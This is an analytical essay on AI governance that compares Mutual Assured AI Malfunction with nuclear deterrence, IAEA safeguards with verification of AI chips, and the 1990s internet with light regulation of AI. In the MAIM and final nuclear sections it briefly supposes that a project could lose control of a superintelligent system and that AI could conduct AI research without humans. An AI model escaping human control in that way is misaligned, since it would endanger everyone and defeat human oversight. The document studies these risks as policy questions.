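Some of the AI counterparts in the table exist but don't work as intended. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. Gibbons compares the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with a company head's power to release a model that others may use to do great harm. Coded locks could stop an officer from using a bomb without permission. A company can similarly refuse to serve a customer, but it can't withdraw copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) once it has published them.

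### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). CAIS AF, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, put the strategy to the Trump administration when it was preparing its AI Action Plan. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

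1. A state that alone had superintelligence might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it. Its rivals would be in danger either way.
2. They would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it was finished.
3. They could do so. Data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and chip supply chains are fragile.
4. A government that expects sabotage gains little by racing for a monopoly, so it holds back or agrees to let rivals check what it is doing.

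The sabotage could start with covert interference in a training run and escalate through cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. The main red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence whose stability is easier to verify.

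*Superintelligence Strategy* forecasts that the threat of sabotage will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone, and recommends that people help bring about such a standoff. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the forecast from the recommendation. Someone can accept the forecast and still think the standoff too dangerous to encourage.

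#### Whether it resembles nuclear deterrence

Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD. Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas under MAIM each side plans to strike first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the nuclear half of this into a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's nuclear forces, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attempt. A state gains from attacking only if victory is worth more than

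V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose that D is 100 and I is 1. With a 90 per cent chance of disarming the enemy, victory has to be worth about 12 to justify a first strike. With a 10 per cent chance, as when the enemy has submarines at sea, it has to be worth 910, so each side can safely wait. In the paper's model of an AGI race, waiting is not safe, because the leader dominates the follower completely if it succeeds, and the follower is ruined too if the leader builds AGI that it can't control.

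That result depends on assuming complete domination. The loser of an AI race between the United States and China would still have nuclear submarines, which it could use to resist conquest. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures would defeat attempts to do so. If Fearon is right, losing the race would be much less terrible, and each country would have less reason to sabotage its rival.

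Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics like Mazarr that they never meant Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to meet the conditions for mutual assured destruction (MAD). They say that MAIM works by preemption rather than retaliation, and that they compared it with MAD only as a teaching aid. This answers the complaint that MAIM lacks a second strike, but it also means that the Cold War's long peace is no evidence that MAIM would work, because MAIM would keep the peace in a different way.

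Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Attacks on nuclear programmes are closer precedents, and their record is mixed. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites but decided not to, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq put far more people and money into a secret weapons programme. Neither China nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with at the time. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless, although they note that Kennedy risked nuclear war over Cuba.

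#### Red lines

Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that mutual assured destruction has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis explains why a red line is harder to draw for AI. AI takes over research gradually, so a state can approach full automation without any single step that would justify an attack. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to rely on spies to work it out.

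Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that a red line can be vague. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a blackout is obvious, whereas two governments could honestly disagree about whether a recursion has begun if human researchers still approve the experiments that AI systems design and run.

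Inspections would help, and under the MAIM proposal states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs to see what its rival is doing before it can threaten to punish it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with espionage and sabotage and add inspections later, keeping the threat of sabotage to enforce any agreement. The superpowers followed roughly this order with satellites, but they had been photographing each other's missile sites for years before they agreed to allow it in 1972. A missile silo is also much easier to interpret from above than a data centre.

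#### Whether sabotage would work

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers save copies of a model as they train it and can go back to the last good one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept making progress. A few war games are weak evidence, but their results are consistent with Stuxnet's record. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent the attack.

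Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence. They argue that delay gives states time to negotiate, and that a government that protects its project against attack has less to spend on research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that deterrence could slow AI, though not halt it permanently. They warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left.

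Mazarr most fears that both sides would watch each other with near-paranoia and attack on a misreading. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this a danger of any race to superintelligence and say that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. They are probably right that the danger would exist without MAIM, but a government that has prepared attacks on its rival's data centres and promised to carry them out is also less free to hold back when its intelligence is poor.

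#### Resilience instead of sabotage

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse and protect its own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry, along with defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, and draws on what stabilized the Cold War. A dispersed network of data centres would be a closer counterpart to the missile submarine than anything in MAIM. MAIM's proponents advise states against protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

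Mazarr's plan depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither country faces sudden defeat. If one country leapt far ahead, the other's surviving data centres would not be enough to protect it, and it would have to rely on its nuclear weapons.

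## International control of nuclear technology

Deterrence restrains the states that have nuclear weapons. Nearly all other states have promised by treaty not to build them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether they keep that promise. People who want governments to control AI jointly often cite this record. They argue that since the world agreed to inspect a dangerous technology and only a few states built the bomb, an "IAEA for AI" could keep the most dangerous AI under control.

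### The calls for an AI agency

Sam Altman named the IAEA as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Later that month he and two colleagues at OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, which proposed an international authority over any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models.

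In September 2026 a diplomat running for UN secretary-general called for governments to regulate AI much as they regulate nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The following week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre's summary of that week for the campaign group he leads, adds that Altman and two other company heads briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. By this account, Altman asked for much less than the authority he had proposed in 2023.

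Britain had not signed the Finnish-led declaration, as Wingate (2026) noted in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. But on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would have four parts:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
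- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), cites no nuclear precedent. Burnham also cited none when he set out the four principles to a committee of MPs, in the exchange that Liam Byrne (2026) published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, but he said the experts might work inside the AI companies, which would make them something like resident inspectors. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. The first attempt to control nuclear technology failed because the two leading powers could not agree.

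### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant itself. They thought inspection alone would fail, since a country could use the same plants for energy or for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess its intentions. If the authority alone could lawfully run such plants, one run by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

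Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a version of this plan to the UN that June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and the controls set up later, and would not give up its veto. In December ten countries voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

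Researchers whose work Hatz reviews blame the failure on growing hostility between the two powers, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues add that the Soviet government saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. They warn that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. The warning is sensible, although Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and might have rejected any plan that stopped it.

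President Eisenhower proposed a much weaker agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The agency would help countries use nuclear energy and check that they didn't divert this help to weapons. It was founded as the IAEA in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. Röhrlich argues that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks, draw attention away from its military uses and shape the new world order. Vermeer accepts that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, even though it also produced many of the institutions that later restrained that spread.

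At first the agency inspected only research reactors, and only with the state's agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, extended inspections to all the nuclear material in most countries. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspection. In return they could have peaceful nuclear technology, and the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 promised to negotiate towards disarmament, though they kept their weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They see no similar understanding about AI yet.

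According to Röhrlich, it is too simple to say that Hiroshima united the world against nuclear weapons. Critics of the analogy often say this, and add that AI has had no such shock. The dates support Röhrlich, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy also thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading. A disaster caused by AI might therefore not lead to quick agreement either.

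### How safeguards work

The IAEA calls its system of checks "safeguards". It works roughly like this:

1. A state declares all its nuclear material and where it is.
2. The operator of each plant keeps accounts, and inspectors check them by measuring the material themselves.
3. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has moved anything.
4. If the state can't explain a discrepancy, the agency's board of 35 countries can find it in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

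The accounts work like a shop's stocktaking. For each period, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

M = B + A − R − E

where B is the amount at the beginning, A is what the plant added, R is what it removed and E is what the inspectors find at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 30. It should have 110 left. If inspectors find 108, then 2 kilograms are missing. The agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so this would be worrying but not yet alarming.

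Measurement errors make the sum less useful at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, an error of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, would be normal. This is one reason inspectors also need cameras and seals.

North Korea's case shows the difference between detecting a violation and stopping it. In 1992 the country said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993. China could have vetoed sanctions, and the Council imposed none until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

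A state can also stop cooperating. In September 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that the agency had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran and had carried out no on-site checks there for more than six months, apart from one visit to a power station in June (Anadolu Ajansı, *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*). An AI agency that depended on the Security Council would have the same weakness, and the two leading AI powers both have a veto there.

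### Iraq and the stronger inspections

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors into its declared sites. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Iraq's main declared nuclear centre, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not visited.

The inspectors had missed it largely because governments had never asked them to look. When countries with nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, negotiated the rules around 1970, they worried about their commercial secrets, so inspections concentrated on declared material. According to Röhrlich, states adopted the instruments they could agree on, even if others would have been harder to cheat.

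In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra, voluntary agreement. States that accept it declare much more, including their uranium mines and the factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. They still rely on governments for many of their leads because the agency has no spies.

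Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reviews the record of nuclear inspections. Inspections that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones, although others discovered the weapons programmes, or the states abandoned them, before they produced a bomb. Stronger inspections have had no known major failure. But Baker knows of only a few serious attempts to cheat the strongest systems, and an undiscovered secret plant would not appear in the record.

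### What the short version leaves out

Inspectors can report that a state is building a bomb, but it took other institutions to make states want bombs less and to withhold the parts.

**Export-control clubs.** In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on what its members may sell and on what conditions. The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that all seven states that launched a dedicated weapons project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took about 17 years. Hymans attributes most of the delay to bad management by authoritarian governments, although effective export controls would be expected to produce the same pattern. Pakistan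 got around the controls by using stolen centrifuge designs and buying parts from European firms.

West Germany, Japan and South Korea could all have built nuclear weapons, but the United States guaranteed their security. When South Korea tried to buy a French plant for separating plutonium in the 1970s, American officials warned that it was putting the alliance at risk, and it gave up the purchase. In a statistical study, Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that states with such guarantees were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, though Britain and France built them despite being allied to the United States. The South Korean case is still the clearest evidence that any of these institutions worked, because the government wanted the technology, had a seller and backed down under pressure.

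During the Second World War, the United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good ore. The Soviets took four years, using uranium from Central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Restrictions on uranium sales later left India's power stations short of fuel but didn't prevent India from testing more bombs in 1998. Uranium is too common for controls on ore alone to stop a determined state. Enriching uranium is much harder than obtaining it, so suppliers guard centrifuge technology more closely.

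New IAEA inspectors practise measuring real plutonium and uranium at Los Alamos, and laboratories in several countries analyse the samples that inspectors bring back. Without these laboratories, the agency could not have caught North Korea's false declaration. The laboratories restrained proliferation only indirectly, by making cheating more likely to be detected.

Some of these have counterparts for AI. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and Britain's AI Security Institute could train people to test models. The security guarantees are harder to replace. A West German government that wanted a bomb to deter an attack could accept American protection instead, but protection can't replace the profits, medicines and scientific results that people expect from AI. The closest counterpart among the works Hatz reviews is Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which proposes that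 countries that regulate advanced AI share its benefits and withhold chips from those that stay outside.

### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". Four countries had them at the time. Six more have built them since, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) lists the nine countries that have or probably have them today: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Vermeer counts this small number as one of the successes of nuclear governance, since dozens of countries could have built or acquired a bomb.

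It was a success, but the gap between 25 and nine doesn't measure what the inspectors achieved. Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to prevent, and he may have overestimated how many governments would want an expensive weapon that frightened their neighbours. He was also worried even though the IAEA had already existed for more than five years. The treaty, the guarantees, the export controls and decisions by governments such as Sweden's that a bomb would make them less safe all helped to keep the number down afterwards.

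Nine states have nuclear weapons, and that many may be too many for AI. Nuclear governance is considered a success even though Pakistan and North Korea obtained the bomb, because deterrence has so far prevented nuclear war. Those who fear catastrophe from AI believe that a single project could lose control of a superintelligent system. If they are right, an agency that stopped most projects but missed one would have failed.

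### What 43 studies take from the nuclear case

Hatz looked for English-language works that draw on nuclear history to recommend something about AI. A keyword search of academic databases and the web, followed by a search of reference lists, produced 43. They fall into four areas:

| Problem area | Example of a lesson |
|---|---|
| The early years of a powerful technology | A crisis can briefly make radical plans, such as international ownership, seem realistic |
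| Security and strategy | More spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages countries to deploy less mature systems sooner |
| International institutions and agreements | Verification is easier if inspectors can tell permitted systems from forbidden ones |
| Safety regulation within a country | Developers should have to show that a system's risks are below a limit set in advance |

Critics point to many differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI has uses throughout the economy, and private companies lead its development. It consists largely of software, which is hard to detect, and it changes faster than institutions can respond. Experts also disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks they matter mainly when someone wants to copy a nuclear institution.

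The review can't show how often the comparison misleads people, because it left out works that made no recommendations about AI. Work by a historian who concluded that nuclear history offers no guidance would probably not be among the 43. Hatz reports that most of the works that discuss an IAEA for AI stress the model's limits, and that many of their authors would rather combine features of several institutions than copy one.

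The review includes Jeffrey Ding's study of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple advice was easy to pass on, but more complex systems required engineers to work closely together, and each side risked revealing secrets. This lesson requires little similarity between the two technologies, since rivals who want to share AI safety methods may face the same difficulty even though those methods have nothing to do with reactors.

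### Chips compared with uranium

Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because verification was practically impossible. He cited the secrecy of the leading projects, the vast number of users and how easily AI can be built into other systems.

Baker avoids most of these problems by not trying to inspect AI in general. He considers only the training of large models, which takes thousands of specialized chips. A treaty might, for example, require a developer to stop training a model once it reached a certain score on a test of skill at cyberattacks. Verification could work like this:

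1. States declare their large data centres, and inspectors count the chips and check that nobody has tampered with them.
2. A mechanism on each chip keeps evidence of what it has been computing. In a design by Yonadav Shavit, the chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights.
3. The developer later provides a record of the training run, and inspectors check that it accounts for the snapshots.
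4. Sales records and intelligence agencies help to find chips that nobody has declared.

Baker then asks whether each difficulty is worse than one that states overcame in nuclear arms control. Companies would dislike revealing where their data centres are, but the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. By his rough estimate, direct inspection would cost about the same as nuclear inspection or less. A lack of legal powers could also be overcome, since all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. His conditions are that engineers develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and that governments set up a limited system early so that they can strengthen it quickly when they want to.

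The comparison with uranium holds in some respects and fails in others.

| | Bomb material | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Gives off radiation | Chips give off none, though a large data centre needs a lot of power and cooling |
| Production | Few countries can enrich uranium or separate plutonium | A few factories make the most advanced chips |
| Amount that matters | About 8 kilograms of plutonium | No fixed number of chips, since better methods let developers do more with fewer |
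| Peaceful use | Power reactors usually need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, bombs about 90 | The same chips can train a medical model or one that attacks computers |
| Copying | Nobody can copy a kilogram of plutonium | Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them |

Röhrlich warns against overstating how clearly nuclear technology divides into peaceful and military uses. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and most proliferation crises were disputes about where peaceful use ended. Negotiators agreed on those limits over many years, and they could agree on some for AI.

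Inspectors learn less from counting chips than from counting plutonium. If all the plutonium is accounted for, nobody has made a bomb from it, but a developer could train a forbidden model while every chip stayed where it should be. Verification therefore depends on the mechanism that records what the chips did. A project might also eventually need so few chips that it could hide them. Baker proposes to keep updating the inspection threshold, which would bring more and smaller data centres under inspection and raise the cost.

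The most serious objection is that model weights can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Hatz notes that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Vermeer notes that the US government tried and failed to stop the spread of free encryption software, and therefore advises policymakers to be wary of any plan that relies on controlling the distribution of model weights.

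Chip controls would still have some value after a model leaked, because a thief would need chips to run it, and a lot of them to run thousands of copies. But a criminal who wanted to attack one hospital might need very few.

Inspectors' initial failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme was serious, but Iraq had no bomb when they uncovered it, and governments had time to write better rules. If inspectors missed an AI project and its model's weights leaked, governments could improve the rules for later models but could not undo the leak.

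## The internet as a precedent for light regulation

People who want more control over AI cite nuclear technology, and those who want less usually cite the internet. They argue that the United States left the internet alone in the 1990s and it flourished, so AI will flourish too if Congress shows the same restraint. They usually leave out public funding, an antitrust case and the rules that bound telephone companies.

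### The argument in Congress

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cited the internet as a precedent for regulating AI lightly at a hearing on 8 May 2025 (*Winning the AI Race*, 2025). He said Washington's approach to the early internet had been "intentionally and decisively a light touch". As evidence, he cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996, President Clinton's trade agreements and a moratorium on internet taxes that Congress passed in 1998. By 2000, he said, the country had seen five straight years of record gains in productivity and investment growth. Sam Altman, who was testifying, agreed that what had happened with the internet needed to happen again. Cruz and the former senator Phil Gramm made a similar argument in a 2024 op-ed, according to Lawfare.

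That September Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act. According to a Senate Commerce Committee release, the bill would let a company that develops or uses AI ask the government to waive a specific federal rule that hinders its work. The government could grant a two-year waiver under a written agreement that makes the company responsible for limiting risks to health and consumers. Contract, negligence, copyright and consumer-protection law would still apply.

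In testimony for the House subcommittee hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer (2025) said that Congress had let digital technology be "born free" in the 1990s. He wanted Congress to override state laws on the most advanced AI models, and argued that America would never have led in computing under "50 State Computer Bureaus".

Congress has not yet done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes what happened next. President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, then asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The House bill closest to that goal is the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of very large models. Its sponsors are now rewriting it so that stricter state laws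 would remain in force.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026 where both sides spoke. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that conflicting state rules cost small firms the most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to override state laws for three years, saying that three years "is a lifetime in AI."

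### The 1997 framework

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz says that Clinton "signed into law an executive order" on the internet. The White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997) contains something more modest, a directive telling the heads of federal agencies which principles to follow. The principles come from *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a policy report that the White House published in July 1997:

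1. The private sector should lead.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce.
3. Where governments have to act, they should aim for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment".
4. They should recognize the internet's unique qualities and not assume that rules for telephones or broadcasting fit it.
5. They should help online commerce to grow across borders.

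These principles support Cruz's reading. But Clinton's officials also acknowledged that the government had helped finance the early internet, and they wanted treaties against piracy and a uniform commercial code for online contracts. For telecommunications, they endorsed interconnection at fair prices, antitrust safeguards, open access to networks and an independent regulator. They wanted online services to be able to reach customers "on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms". Some of this was advice to foreign governments, but the United States already had such a regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). So although the officials wanted few rules for online businesses, they supported firm rules for the companies that owned the networks.

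They also made self-regulation conditional, since the administration would "reevaluate this policy" if industry failed to protect people's privacy. In a joint statement with Australia a year later, the White House (1998) advised a "light touch" when regulation is necessary.

Cruz's other two examples from Congress are weaker. He described the tax moratorium as lasting ten years, but the 1998 law set it at three, and Congress extended it later. The moratorium restricted taxes and left the states free to regulate online business in other ways. Thierer himself thinks the Telecommunications Act kept most of the old regulation and gave the FCC new powers.

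### What stood behind the internet's growth

The Defense Department's research agency paid for the internet's early research and test networks, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran the main American backbone from the 1980s. Vermeer calls the government a "funder-facilitator" that bought risky early versions of the technology and let researchers decide how to build them. The NSF told its regional networks to find commercial customers, encouraged companies to build their own long-distance networks, and closed its backbone in 1995 once those networks could carry the traffic.

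The technical standards came from open groups of engineers, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force. Anyone could read their specifications and build on them without paying for a licence. These groups are the best example of the private sector leading. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, found "an amazing degree of synergy" between its own work and the proposals in Clinton's framework (W3C, 1997).

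The telephone rules took longer to develop. In 1966 the FCC began the first of three proceedings called the Computer Inquiries. AT&T owned most of the country's telephone lines, and any company that sold computing over a distance needed them. If AT&T sold computing too, it could overcharge its rivals for lines or use its telephone profits to undercut them. The FCC's answer, which it settled in 1980, worked like this:

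1. It divided services into "basic" ones, which carry information unchanged, and "enhanced" ones, which store or process it.
2. It left enhanced services unregulated, so nobody needed permission to start one.
3. It kept basic services under regulation. Carriers had to sell lines to all customers on published terms.
4. AT&T could sell enhanced services only through a separate company, which had to buy its lines on the same terms as everyone else.

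In 1986 the FCC began to replace the separate-company requirement with accounting and access rules, but carriers still had to provide lines to their competitors.

The Justice Department had sued AT&T under antitrust law, and the two sides settled in 1982. At the start of 1984, AT&T gave up its local networks to seven regional companies. The settlement barred these companies from long-distance service and, until 1991, from information services. AT&T, MCI and Sprint competed for long-distance customers, including the companies building internet backbones.

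Long-distance companies had to pay local phone companies a per-minute fee called an access charge. In 1983 the FCC exempted enhanced services from it. The exemption was supposed to be temporary, and in 1987 the FCC proposed to end it. Computer users protested what they called a "modem tax", and the FCC dropped the proposal.

In February 1996, Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, with exceptions that include copyright and federal criminal law. It also lets them remove posts without becoming liable for the rest.

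The internet also depended on less immediate conditions. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2025) lists some that AI depends on, including the rule of law and California's ban on noncompete agreements, which lets engineers leave to start rival firms. Californian AI companies already have these, so omitting them does little harm to an argument from the internet to AI.

### A dial-up provider in 1995

Suppose someone opens an internet service in an American town in 1995. It has 500 customers who each pay $20 a month, for a monthly income of $10,000. Each customer spends 20 hours a month online, connecting through a modem that makes an ordinary local call. The provider has 50 telephone lines at $30 each, or $1,500 in total, and a leased line to a national network.

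Without the exemption, the local telephone company could have charged it by the minute. At 3 cents, roughly what long-distance companies paid at each end of a call, the monthly bill would have been:

500 customers × 20 hours × 60 minutes × $0.03 = $18,000

That is almost twice the provider's income. To cover it, the provider would have had to raise its price from $20 to $56.

| Rule | What it did for the provider |
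|---|---|
| Exemption from access charges | Saved $18,000 a month |
| Computer Inquiries | Entitled it to lines on published terms, and let it open without a licence |
| Break-up of AT&T | Gave it competing long-distance networks from which to buy, and delayed the local telephone company's entry into its business |
| FCC rules on equipment | Let customers plug in any approved modem |
| Flat-rate local calls, under state regulation | Let most customers stay online for hours at no extra charge |
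| Open standards | Let it join the internet without paying for the protocols |
| Section 230 | Nothing until 1996 |

The last row matters because people often credit Section 230 with the whole boom. In May 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post as its publisher, partly because it screened messages. That ruling would have given our provider good reason to leave its discussion board unmoderated. Section 230 removed the risk that moderating would make it liable, but thousands of companies were starting to offer internet access before the law passed.

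The sum measures the provider's savings and doesn't show that the internet would have failed without the exemption. Telephone companies earned money from the extra lines people ordered for their modems, so they might have settled for a lower charge. Computers were also getting cheaper, and the first popular web browser had appeared in 1993.

In 2003, the telecommunications lawyer Robert Cannon called the Computer Inquiries a necessary precondition for the internet's success. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) attributes the early internet's "riotous innovation" to open standards and open access to networks. It points out that Google and Facebook began as upstarts that could reach users without asking anyone's permission. Janet Abbate's history *Inventing the Internet* gives more credit to the users. Email, for example, became the most popular use of the military's research network,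 although nobody had built the network for it. Her account supports the optimists' belief in unplanned experiment, though taxpayers had paid for the network.

### The defence of the light touch

Thierer (2026), in testimony for the hearing *The Telecommunications Act of 1996*, makes a better case than Cruz does because he compares industries in the same country over the same decades. Telephone companies, cable and broadcasting remained under the FCC, while computing, online commerce and smartphone apps mostly avoided FCC regulation. Innovation was much faster in the second group. Thierer concludes that the best thing about the 1996 Act was that Congress, busy with older industries, largely ignored the internet.

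Comparing lightly regulated companies with heavily regulated ones is more informative than listing successes, but the two groups were not independent. Dial-up providers could operate freely partly because telephone companies were regulated. Software also improves faster than cables under any law.

Thierer could add that several of the forgotten institutions were themselves examples of light regulation. The Computer Inquiries left online services unregulated. Regulators created the access charges, partly to keep local telephone service cheap, so the exemption only spared online services a burden that the government had imposed on others. Section 230 also removed a burden. Someone who wants less government would therefore find the public funding, the antitrust case and the duty to sell lines on equal terms hardest to explain.

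Thierer also argues that later attempts to open the telephone network went badly. After 1996 the FCC made local companies lease parts of their networks to rivals at prices it calculated. Three of its main orders ran to 1,575 pages and 6,770 footnotes. Thierer thinks the rules produced more lawsuits than benefits and discouraged investment, and that wireless and fibre soon made them irrelevant. This is a sensible warning to anyone designing access rules for AI. It applies less to the older duty to charge everyone the same published price, because a regulator can check that a carrier does so without working out what the price should be.

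*Law Proofing the Future*, by the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson, defends restraint on more general grounds. Dickinson argues that legislators know too little about a new technology to write good rules for it, and that large companies shape the rules they do write. When Mississippi required social networks to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there. He would leave most problems to general law, under which "fraud is still fraud", and let judges adapt it case by case.

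This argument is hard to reconcile with Section 230, which Thierer calls the foundation of America's digital success. Congress wrote it for a new technology, within a year of the Prodigy ruling, because it disliked how a judge had applied general law. Defenders of light regulation can cite the internet as a precedent for leaving AI to the courts or for protecting AI companies from them, but these are different policies.

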